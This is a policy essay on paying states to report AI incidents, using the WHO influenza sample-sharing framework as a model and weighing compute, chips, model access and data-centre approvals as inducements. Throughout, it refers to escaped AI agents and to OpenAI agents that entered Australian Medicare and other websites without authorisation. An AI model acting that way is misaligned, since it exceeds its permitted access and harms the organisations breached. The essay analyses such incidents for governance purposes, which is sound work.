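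Help induces a state to report, though, only to the extent that the state would lose it by staying silent. If Brazil would seize the server whenever it found out, reporting would benefit the United States only by preventing the harm that an earlier seizure avoids.

Other states could also offer standing membership of something valuable, such as a shared testing programme, and withdraw it from any member they caught concealing an incident. This would raise K, but the threat of losing membership counts only in proportion to the chance of being caught, so membership is a poor substitute for detection. In the original example, where that chance is 30 per cent, membership would have to be worth 150 to have the same effect as a payment of 45. If the chance were only 10 per cent, the payment would be 75 and membership would have to be worth 750.

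Giving governments a continuing benefit and excluding those caught hiding incidents has advantages when detection is reasonably good. Nobody has to negotiate a reward when an incident happens, and a single benefit covers every incident. If exclusion lasted five years, a benefit worth 30 a year would be enough in the original example, assuming governments value later benefits as much as immediate ones. The benefit could even be access to other members' warnings. But the threat of exclusion has to be believable, and members that depend on American technology might hesitate to expel the United States.

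### Whether the warning is worth the price

A warning must be worth more than S to the states offering the inducement, and in the Australian case it might not have been. The stolen statistics were not very sensitive, so Australia had little reason to offer much for a warning, apart from the chance to close the hole before someone else used it. Warnings about grave incidents are the most valuable, but they also require the largest inducement. Whether a bargain is possible depends on whether the harm to other countries grows faster with the severity of the incident than the home state's own losses do.

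Several countries often benefit from the same warning. Suppose a warning is worth 30 each to Portugal and Brazil, and its price is 45. Neither would pay that alone, although they would gain 15 in total by buying it together. Each also has a reason to wait for the other to pay, because news of an escaped AI agent is likely to spread once one government has it.

Other states cannot tell which reports they would have received without paying. If the United States would report six incidents out of ten anyway, and other states paid 45 for each of the ten, they would spend 450 on four additional warnings. Each of those would have to be worth at least 112.5 to them to justify the payment. These states also cannot judge what a warning is worth before hearing it, and afterwards they have no need to pay, so they would have to commit themselves in advance, with money or equipment already set aside. *Bringing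 together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a review of how countries monitor diseases that pass from animals to people, mentions a proposed global fund to compensate countries that report outbreaks. It also warns that compensation requires readily available funds, which is difficult for poorer countries.

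## Virus samples for vaccines: the pandemic influenza bargain

For one disease, governments agreed before an emergency on what countries would get in return for sharing virus samples. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which the WHO's member states adopted in 2011, countries send samples of dangerous new influenza viruses to a network of laboratories, and companies that use the network promise vaccines, medicines and money. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, called it the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind in public health. She runs the secretariat and so has reason to praise it, but the framework is now 15 years old, long enough to judge what such a trade can get from a government.

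### Indonesia's refusal

In the mid-2000s, health officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but often killed those it did, would start to spread easily from person to person. The virus had already hit Indonesia hard, but in late 2006 the Indonesian government stopped sending samples to the WHO, which needed them to track changes in the virus and help manufacturers develop vaccines.

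According to the article *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the government reportedly acted because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given the WHO. The WHO had also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of samples from its network without the consent of the countries that supplied the samples.

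Indonesia complained that developing countries supplied the viruses, companies in rich countries received them free, and the suppliers then could not afford the patented products. Experts had separately warned that developing countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic unless global production changed greatly. Indonesia also argued that the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states rights over the biological resources in their territory, covered viruses. Nobody had explicitly applied the treaty to a human pathogen before, according to the paper *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.

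The refusal lasted for most of 2007. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, an article from that year, called it "distressing and potentially dangerous" but reported that other developing countries supported Indonesia. The country repeatedly said it would resume sharing only if it got better access to vaccine made from its samples. In September 2007 it sent some samples again, two months before governments were due to negotiate in Geneva. The prospect of a deal may have encouraged this, but governments did not agree on one until May 2011.

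### How the exchange works

The framework applies to influenza viruses that have infected people and that differ from seasonal strains in a particular surface protein, so that they might cause a pandemic. It excludes seasonal influenza and every other disease. Suppose that such a virus infects a poultry worker in Indonesia. Under the rules in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), the exchange runs as follows:

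1. Indonesia's National Influenza Centre, a laboratory that the government has designated and the WHO recognises, obtains a sample from the patient.
2. The centre sends the sample to one of the WHO's more specialised influenza laboratories. Indonesia chooses which one.
3. The specialised laboratory analyses the virus and reports the results to Indonesia and the WHO. It may also prepare a modified virus from which companies can make vaccine.
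4. A company that wants the virus signs a contract with the WHO, in which it promises certain benefits.
5. If a pandemic begins, the company delivers what it promised, and the WHO distributes it.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on governments' goodwill. The framework is a non-binding resolution under which countries "should" provide samples quickly, "as feasible". The contracts, which make up most of the arrangement, are binding.

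#### The laboratory contract

When laboratories join the network, they accept a standard contract, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1, that covers every transfer of a sample between them. Neither the sending nor the receiving laboratory should seek intellectual property rights over the sample, which addresses Indonesia's complaint about patents. The receiving laboratory must also invite scientists from the country of origin to take part in research on the sample, and must credit them in publications. An electronic system records where each sample goes.

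The clause most important to the bargain allows a laboratory to pass a sample outside the network only to an organisation that has signed a contract with the WHO. This gave the WHO leverage, because manufacturers could no longer obtain the viruses from the network without promising something in return.

#### The company contract

The contract with outside organisations is called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2. A maker of vaccines or antiviral medicines has to choose at least two of six commitments:

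- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at an affordable price
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it free of royalties

The 10 per cent is a starting point, negotiable between 5 and 20 per cent. A company can sign without giving away any doses, for instance by reserving vaccine for sale and licensing its technology. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose only one commitment from a similar list. Disputes go to binding arbitration if negotiation fails.

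The country that supplied the virus is not a party to this contract, and its companies, hospitals and health ministry have no claim on the manufacturer. The WHO distributes the benefits according to health risk and need, with priority for developing countries.

#### The yearly contribution

Manufacturers that use the network also pay an annual "partnership contribution", whether or not there is an outbreak. Together they owe half of the network's running costs. These were about US$56.5 million in 2010, which would make the contribution about US$28 million a year. Payments began in 2012. The money funds pandemic preparation, pandemic response and the secretariat that runs the framework, according to WHO's progress report for 2024, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025).

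### What the framework has delivered

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that companies have contributed US$350 million so far. That is a little over 12 years of payments at the 2010 rate, so companies seem to have paid most of what they owed. WHO has used the money to support 86 countries, for example by training laboratory staff. Huvos describes these funds as a limited supplement to other money.

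The WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, but the total is a poor measure of vaccine supply because it includes universities and research institutes as well as companies. Together, the signatories have promised about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antiviral medicine, and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

The WHO states the amount of vaccine it could obtain as a share of production, about 11 per cent, because nobody knows how many doses factories will be able to make in a pandemic. If they produced a billion doses, the WHO would have access to about 110 million. That would be enough for 55 million people if each needed two doses, a small part of the population of developing countries. The 11 per cent includes both donated doses and doses that the WHO would have to buy.

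No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so no company has yet had to deliver the vaccine. COVID-19 did not test the contracts because it is not influenza. In a pandemic, a government could stop a factory in its territory from exporting the promised doses, because the contract binds only the company. Governments that ignored the WHO's advice against travel restrictions in 2009 might well do this too.

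The framework also gives an individual country little reason to share. Because benefits depend on risk and need, a country that kept its samples could still receive vaccine in a pandemic. In the previous section's model, a government does not lose S by withholding. If many countries stopped sending samples, companies would have less reason to sign contracts and everyone's benefits would shrink, but each government can hope that the others will keep the system going. The framework has functioned anyway, which suggests that most countries share for other reasons, such as the laboratory analysis they get back, or that sharing is only a small burden.

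### Samples, not early warnings

Sending a virus sample abroad might do a government little further harm, because it has often already admitted that it has an outbreak. *Data, disease and diplomacy*, a study of how countries share influenza data, lists economic damage and the stigma of having "caused" a pandemic among the reasons for keeping outbreak data from other countries. A government that has announced its outbreak has already suffered much of this harm. Suppose that trade losses and blame make up 80 of the 100 units of R in the illustrative model. After the announcement, the government has only 20 left to lose by handing over a sample, so a modest benefit may be enough to persuade it.

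The bargain was therefore about samples. The duty to notify other countries of an outbreak is in the International Health Regulations, and the framework only reaffirms governments' obligations under them. The meningitis vaccine scheme in Africa came closer to rewarding countries for reporting, because a country had to show its case numbers to get the vaccine.

One part of the influenza framework would also have rewarded early admission. It called for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, including 50 million for "affected countries" to help contain the first outbreaks. A country counts as affected only if it has laboratory-confirmed cases, so a government that hid its cases could not have asked for these doses. But the stockpile was to rely on donations from manufacturers, and the WHO's 15-year totals list a share of future production but no stored doses.

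The yearly contribution may have indirectly led to earlier warnings, since a country with better laboratories can find an outbreak sooner. The WHO's totals cover money and countries, not the days between a first case and a report, so they don't show whether this happened.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

The WHO's members are trying to extend the exchange to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share pathogens that could cause a pandemic and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline, which cast doubt on when the agreement could take effect, as Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported.

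The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The new target is the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that negotiators claimed "significant progress" on access and benefits and planned further rounds in January, February and March. Influenza is therefore still the only disease with a working global exchange of this kind, twenty years after Indonesia's refusal.

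The main dispute is over whether companies must provide benefits. African countries and the Group for Equity, a bloc of developing countries, want standard contracts between companies and the WHO to make benefits mandatory. Several European countries with strong pharmaceutical industries object that mandatory terms would stifle research, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Extended*. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round in September raised contracts.

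Countries also disagree about access to the genetic sequences of pathogens. Developed countries want users to be able to download them anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The WHO would then not know which companies had used a sequence, and could not ask them for vaccine in return. This matters more than it did in 2006, because a company can now start designing a vaccine from a sequence alone, as several did for COVID-19 in January 2020. The influenza framework controls physical samples but largely left sequences for later discussion.

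A warning about an AI incident is more like a virus's genetic sequence than a physical sample. The network addresses of an escaped agent fit in a short message that the recipient can copy and use without anyone noticing. A state that wanted something in return from everyone who benefits from its warning would face the same difficulty as a country whose virus sequence is on a public website.

The benefits would also come too late. Under the draft described by Health Policy Watch, participating companies would donate 10 per cent of their vaccines or medicines only in a pandemic, not in a "public health emergency of international concern", which the WHO can declare earlier. A government deciding whether to report its first cases could not count on any of those doses. To encourage early warning, a benefit would have to be available while the outbreak was still small.

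In other respects, the annex could apply closer to the moment of warning than the influenza framework does. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that negotiators in the September round discussed what governments must do when they detect a dangerous pathogen, but did not reach consensus. They were also still discussing how to define such a pathogen and whether to exclude influenza viruses.

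### Does the bargain fit news of an AI incident?

Four conditions made the influenza exchange possible. Indonesia had virus samples that others needed, it could withhold them, it lacked the vaccines it wanted in return, and those vaccines could be supplied through a standard contract. The table applies these conditions to a frontier state that has learned of an AI incident at one of its companies.

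| Condition | Indonesia with H5N1 samples | Frontier state with news of an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Holds something others need | Yes, samples for tracking the virus and making vaccine | Yes, if the developer has told the government |
| Can withhold it | Yes, and openly | Yes at first, but only in secret |
| Lacks what others offer | Yes, affordable vaccine | No for the United States, partly for China |
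| Can receive payment through a standard contract | Yes, companies must sign to get the virus | No, anyone who hears a warning can use it |

#### Withholding in secret

A state can quickly lose the bargaining power it gets from withholding samples or information. In 2016, Brazil's laws on the transfer of biological material hindered access to samples of the Zika virus during an outbreak there. Whether such laws do more harm than good is disputed, but negotiations over terms became pointless when the virus reached Puerto Rico, where researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could easily obtain it. An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and its home state stops being the only source of information about an incident as soon as a victim notices the intrusion, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, so there would be no time to negotiate terms for each incident.

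A secret incident is also harder to bargain over. It was already public that people in Indonesia were catching bird flu, so the government could announce that it had samples and name its terms. If a government offered to trade news of an escaped AI agent, the offer would reveal that an incident had happened, which is much of what the government wanted to keep secret.

Other states could get around this by agreeing terms before any incident occurs, but they would then struggle to check whether the home state was complying. If Indonesia reported ten cases of bird flu and sent no samples, other governments would know that samples were missing. But if the United States accepted a yearly payment for all future warnings and then kept quiet about an incident, nobody abroad would know that it owed them a warning. Even a generous contract would therefore depend on outside detection of incidents.

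#### Offering a state what it already has

The United States already has compute and strong models, so offering them would be like offering vaccine to the country that manufactures it. China is mainly short of advanced chips.

Rich countries with their own vaccine makers also joined the influenza exchange, as the WHO's members adopted the framework unanimously. But these countries mainly provided benefits in return for virus samples, which their companies needed. The network also gave them risk assessments and early warnings based on viruses from all over the world, which they could not have produced alone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an exchange of warnings between states, which would not require any state to supply chips.

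#### No gate and no product

The company contract works because the WHO's network controls access to the virus. A manufacturer has to sign before it receives a sample, which it uses to make a product it can sell. Its 10 per cent contribution grows automatically with the size of the emergency, and it earns money from the other 90 per cent.

A warning about an AI agent has no such gate. If the United States told Portugal which addresses to block but withheld them from Spain because Spain had not paid, the agent could still use Spanish servers to attack Portugal, so Portugal would have reason to pass the warning on. Most recipients also would not earn money from the warning that they could use to pay for it. A hospital that blocks an intruder avoids a loss but has no new product to sell.

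Cybersecurity companies are the closest equivalent to the vaccine makers, since they could sell protection based on early technical details. A contract could require them to protect hospitals in poorer countries free of charge in return for those details. This might be good for the hospitals, but it would give the US government little reason to warn anyone, because the benefits would go to other countries.

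## Compute and model access as payment to the leading states

The influenza exchange promised countries vaccine, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be compute or access to strong models. No government appears to have offered either in return for incident warnings. The evidence therefore comes from proposals for similar bargains and from figures on who is short of compute.

The payment could take several forms:

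- chips, or permission to buy them
- rented data-centre time, where the recipient uses machines that stay in another country
- a share of an international cluster, a large data centre that several governments would fund and divide among themselves
- access to models that developers keep from the public, or to the tools that government institutes use to test models

### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

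*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveys such offers. A state could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and skilled people. It could also share access to finished systems, or a portion of the profits. The paper suggests frontier states could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. It compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons.

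One argument for sharing benefits is that countries with weaker AI industries may stay out of safety agreements because they fear the rules will hold those industries back, and shared benefits would make up for that loss. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on an AI governance blog, makes a similar argument from the US government's viewpoint. It suggests that Washington could give allies monitored access to its best private models if they took steps at home to stop the spread of AI weapons.

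Both proposals aim mostly at getting countries to join agreements, which is easier to reward than reporting. Joining is public, so other governments can confirm it before they deliver anything, but nobody abroad can check whether a country has reported every incident.

The leading states also provide the benefits in these proposals. Dennis and colleagues cite an American partnership that pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI, and a Chinese initiative that promises "shared benefits". In the Medicare case, too, the developer made the offer. OpenAI offered Australia credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund after its agents had entered government websites, as Zahn reported in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

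Both works consider offering benefits to a rival frontier state. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes giving competitors specialised defensive models if they stop certain dangerous projects and do not steal American model files. In both cases the United States would provide the benefits to a country such as China, and neither work explains who could offer benefits to the United States.

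The post also separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. It argues that ordinary benefits may not be enough to make a state give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. Reporting an incident is a much smaller concession, but in the earlier model the benefits needed to induce a report rose steeply with what the state would lose by reporting. For the gravest incidents, those benefits could amount to power-sharing.

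In one example from Dennis and colleagues' paper, the United States gives other governments, including China, data on objects in orbit without payment, so that their satellites do not collide. It does this even though the data is sensitive and trust between the two countries is low, because debris from a collision endangers American satellites as well. A warning about an escaped AI agent might also serve the sender's interests if the agent could attack targets in the sender's own country.

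### Compute for the United States

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of recently added AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. If all the other countries gave the United States a tenth of their share in return for incident warnings, which would be a very large sacrifice, the American total would rise by 2.5 per cent. Giving the same amount to China would raise its total by 18 per cent. The true gain for the United States would be smaller than 2.5 per cent, because American companies already own some of the machines in other countries.

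Spending plans show a similar gap. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost about $600 billion, and a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Even spread over ten years, the July figure would be about $235 million a day. A $10 billion fund would cover six weeks of that, although it would be almost 30 times everything companies have paid into the influenza framework. OpenAI may never spend the full amount, but it is only one American company, and the increase between February and July alone was $256 billion.

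The rising target also suggests that American developers want more compute than they have. Other countries, such as Australia, where data centres are awaiting government approval, may be better able to help with land, electricity and planning permission than with chips. Such an offer would mainly influence the developer, which decides whether to write directly to an affected organisation. It would have less effect on officials in Washington, who don't own the data centres but decide whether the US government warns another state.

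### The computing cost of an investigation

Compute could also help with the narrower task of investigating incidents, since a developer may have to search an enormous number of records to find out what its agents did. OpenAI's review of its old logs is the best available measure of how much computing this takes.

OpenAI estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read the 50 petabytes as plain text. According to Zahn, the process starts with a broad search. Three rounds of review by AI systems then narrow the results, and human investigators examine each remaining case. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* adds that the search covers unauthorised access to websites, changes to them, actions involving passwords and the use of sensitive credentials.

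The roughly 7,000 processors are Nvidia GB200s and GB300s, and they cost more than $500,000 a day, or about $3 each per hour. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported that OpenAI expected the work to take months. Six months at this rate would cost about $90 million.

That would be a large bill for a government ministry in a small country, but OpenAI can easily afford it. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*), or about $52.5 million a day. The review costs roughly 1 per cent of a day's spending. OpenAI also uses extra compute to prevent new incidents. It says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

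A shortage of processors is therefore unlikely to explain why OpenAI took until August to find a breach from June. OpenAI had no reason to look before the Hugging Face attack, and foreign compute would not have given it one.

Machines abroad would also be awkward to use. Sending 50 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take 46 days even at full speed. The logs could reveal passwords or the abilities of an unreleased model, so a developer would have good reason to keep them on its own machines.

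A smaller developer, such as a university laboratory or a start-up whose agents work for thousands of customers, might struggle to pay for a search on this scale. A subsidy might then lead to earlier discovery, which matters because detection was the longest delay in the Medicare case. But the US government could provide the subsidy cheaply through American cloud companies. Other states could encourage it to do so, but they would not need to supply the processors.

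### Compute for China

China is short of advanced chips, and the United States controls the supply of most of those China cannot make itself. The US government has already relaxed its restrictions once without asking for incident reports in return. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, to approved customers in China. The government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has since said that there have been few Chinese orders.

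Offering chips in exchange for incident reports cannot change a state's behaviour if the state does not take up the offer. China might not, because Beijing may prefer its companies to buy chips made in China, and those companies have had another way to use better ones. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, in the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Demand for chips fell in China and rose in its neighbours, and commentators regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

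#### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted this rental market. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries.

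The rule would be hard to avoid by splitting a contract or using a middleman. It adds together the computing power of data centres that share work, and it also covers customers who train models for a Chinese company, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago can fall under the rule if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Providers already over the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

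Under the rule, the United States is almost the only government that could reward China with compute. If Malaysia or France wanted to offer China time in a large data centre, the supplier of the chips would need American permission. Building American chips into foreign-made servers would not avoid this requirement, because the rule, as Jones Day notes, makes no exception for products with little American content. Other governments would also need American consent to offer China a substantial share of an international cluster.

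The rule also makes an American offer more valuable. When Chinese companies could rent chips freely, permission to rent was worth little to them. In the model, S counts only what a state would not get anyway. Washington can now grant or refuse a licence to use several thousand chips in a Malaysian data centre, and it can set conditions.

The chips could be provided on the condition that they are used only to investigate incidents. To search its logs with as many processors as OpenAI, a Chinese developer would need more than nine times the 750 chips it can rent without a licence. OpenAI's processors are also newer and faster than H100s. The rule already exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users, so there is a precedent for exempting a particular use.

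Yet such an exemption probably would not persuade Beijing. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has computing power equivalent to about two million H100s, so its largest developers can probably find a few thousand chips for an emergency. They would also be reluctant to send their logs to a data centre that answers to the US government. Chinese companies want foreign compute mainly to build and run better models, which are the uses that worry Washington most.

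### Trading chips for transparency

The case for a wider bargain is that China is short of compute, so the United States could offer it something it values and cannot easily buy elsewhere. No other state can make the United States a similar offer. Rented computing time suits this purpose better than chips because the provider can start with a small amount and withdraw it if it discovers that China has concealed an incident. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps between countries that distrust each other. It also suggests that each side could place valuable resources in escrow and lose them if it breaks the agreement.

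Renting compute abroad could also make incidents harder to hide. An agent that attacked other networks from a Malaysian data centre would leave traces with the operator, whom neither Beijing nor the developer fully controls. Suppose that R, the cost of reporting, is 1,000, and that renting abroad raises the chance of exposure from 30 to 50 per cent. The payment needed to induce reporting would then fall from 675 to 465. But Chinese developers could anticipate the higher risk of exposure and keep their riskiest work at home, so the effect might be much smaller.

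The main objection is that giving a rival compute and model access would strengthen it. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which some forms of sharing narrow the gap between the leading and the lagging state. The lagging state then has a better chance of winning, so it may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, and both sides would have more reason to take risks with safety. More compute for Chinese developers could thus cause more incidents even if Beijing reported them all.

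Renting China a few thousand H100s, well under 1 per cent of its total, would probably hardly change the gap, which is already only about seven months. But an offer that small would also matter little to a government afraid of admitting that a frontier model had been stolen. A bigger offer would be more persuasive but also more dangerous. Any trade of chips for warnings between rivals has this problem, and it is worst for grave incidents, where warnings are most valuable.

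Payment for each warning would also require Washington to send compute to China just after a Chinese system had caused harm, perhaps to American networks, and few American politicians could defend that. A standing benefit would not look like a reward for accidents. But, like the membership in the earlier example, it would have to be worth more than three times as much as a payment if a concealed incident had a 30 per cent chance of being exposed.

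#### The credibility of an American promise

A bargain would also require Beijing to believe that Washington would keep its side, and Beijing has reason for doubt because BIS has changed its position on renting out computing power. BIS had previously advised that such rentals were not subject to export controls, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. It had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers, apparently because it assumed it needed a new law to control remote access, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited these services for Chinese companies, The National Law Review reported. A Chinese company that relied on the earlier advice has little reason to trust a new licence.

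The US government also appears divided. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. The rule could still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. A licence that a later administration might cancel is worth less to Beijing today. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises a similar long-term concern. If the United States had AI so powerful that it could break agreements with few consequences, other states might refuse to rely on its promises at all.

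#### Paying for steps that others can see

A trade might work better if China offered something more visible than future warnings. For example, it could require its AI developers by rule to report harm that their systems cause abroad, which its current rules do not clearly cover, and name an office that answers foreign enquiries at any hour. Washington could check that Beijing had taken these steps before issuing any licence. It could also keep the amount of compute small, because neither step would require China to admit to an incident.

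This bargain would remove one cause of delay, though Beijing might still not pass on what its companies reported. China could reasonably ask for the same in return, since the United States has no such general federal duty either. If both countries changed their laws, the chips might be unnecessary.

### Access to models

A developer can keep more control over model access than a seller can keep over compute delivered as chips. A company that sells access through an application programming interface (API) keeps the model's files on its own computers, so it can read users' requests, refuse some of them and end the service at any time. Chips that have arrived in another country can do any kind of work, and the seller has no simple way to switch them off.

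The developer can also adjust how much it gives away, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to do so. An American company could share a model that is one to three generations old, or a specialised model for a field such as health care. It could also filter out dangerous answers or limit how fast the model runs. These measures would make model access safer to offer a rival than chips, although a user could still learn from the answers and train its own model on them.

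| Form of payment | Can the provider withdraw it? | Can the provider see how the recipient uses it? | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Hardly | Very small | High, if Beijing lets companies buy them |
| Rented data-centre time | Yes | Partly | Very small | High since the November rule |
| Share of an international cluster | Yes, by excluding a member | Partly | Very small | High, but needs American consent |
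| Access to restricted models | Yes | Yes | Small | Moderate, until Chinese models catch up |

Access would still be worth little to the United States, whose own companies make the strongest models. Unreleased Chinese models would interest American experts, but Beijing would probably want to examine unreleased American models in return. Foreign testing tools are more promising, because tests that American developers have never seen could reveal faults that their own tests miss. Britain's AI institute, for example, has been developing ways to share the results of its model tests with partners in other countries. The benefit of foreign tests would be modest, though, and close allies may share them anyway.

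China would gain more. As of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude there, according to Dennis and colleagues. Official access to a leading American model would put Chinese researchers several months ahead of what their own companies could offer. But the benefit would shrink with each new Chinese model, so Washington would have to keep granting access to newer models to maintain it.

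A developer's ability to monitor how its model is used helps it detect incidents. Anthropic noticed the spying campaign that used Claude Code because the intruders worked through its service. If a Chinese company used an American model in the same way, the American developer might discover the misuse without hearing from Beijing. But because the developer can see what users send, a Chinese security agency would not want to give the model the logs of a serious incident. Access would therefore be least useful to China during the emergencies in which other countries most need information.

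The ability to end the service is a credible threat against concealment, but it also makes the offer less attractive from the start. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could withdraw benefits that others had come to depend on, or use them to force concessions. China has spent years trying to reduce its dependence on American technology, so it would probably place less value on a benefit that an American company could suddenly end.

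Model access is worth most to states that have no comparable model of their own and worry less about depending on an American company. A hospital regulator in Portugal, for example, could use a restricted model to find weaknesses in hospital systems before an intruder did. Such access is therefore a more natural offer to non-frontier states than to the United States or China.

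## What other states could offer the United States and China

The United States has most of the world's compute and the strongest models, but its AI companies depend on things that other countries control. Foreign firms make their chips, foreign governments decide whether they may build data centres or sell their products abroad, and foreign investigators sometimes discover things about American models that the developers missed. China depends on some of the same things. A state that controls one of them could offer it as part of a bargain over incident warnings, provided that it can make the offer conditional on reporting and would actually refuse a state that stayed silent.

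### Chip machinery and manufacture

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to manufacture most of the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that these processors need, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and wafer-coating machines used in chipmaking. Neither the United States nor China could replace all of these suppliers within a few years.

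The four governments could agree to hold up export licences for any state they caught hiding an AI incident. But nobody would believe the threat against the United States, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and the other three are American military allies. Companies in all four also need American customers, software and parts, so Washington could retaliate quickly.

Other states have little room to threaten China with the loss of chipmaking equipment, because they already withhold much of it for other reasons. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted more equipment under American pressure. They could offer to relax these limits in return for warnings about AI incidents, but the United States would object for the same reasons it is wary of renting chips to Chinese companies.

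China has made a believable supply threat against the United States. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. It later suspended the ban, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027, roughly in line with the two countries' trade truce, as Voice of America (2026) reported. Short renewals give the other side a continuing reason to cooperate, and a supplier of chip machinery could likewise grant short, renewable maintenance licences. But China can risk such a threat because it does not rely on the United States for its defence.

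### Land, power and approvals for data centres

Land and electricity are easier to withhold. Australia attracts American AI companies because it is cheaper than crowded markets elsewhere and rich in renewable energy, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy capacity in a Sydney data centre. In September 2026, Anthropic signed a lease for part of the Western Downs Digital Park, a campus planned for farmland about 250 km west of Brisbane.

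Several authorities can stop the Western Downs project. Anthropic is only the tenant, and the developer is Zerra DC of Singapore. The campus needs consent from the regional council, the state of Queensland and the grid operator, and the lease needs clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board, according to techAU's *Zerra DC announces 2.16 GW datacenter for Anthropic in Australia* (2026). On 27 November, Queensland ordered the council to delay its decision by 60 business days, into 2027. The planned computing load is 1.44 gigawatts, according to Constantin's *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (2026). Australia's existing data centres together have about 1.6 gigawatts.

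Queensland's reasons were unrelated to incident reports. Its order cites electricity, water and the strain on local infrastructure, according to Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026). Boursorama's *Un État australien suspend la demande d'autorisation d'Anthropic* reported that almost 600 public submissions either opposed the campus or asked for a delay. Policy experts quoted in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) thought the Medicare breach might still make planners give more attention to "social licence", or whether a company benefits the community where it operates.

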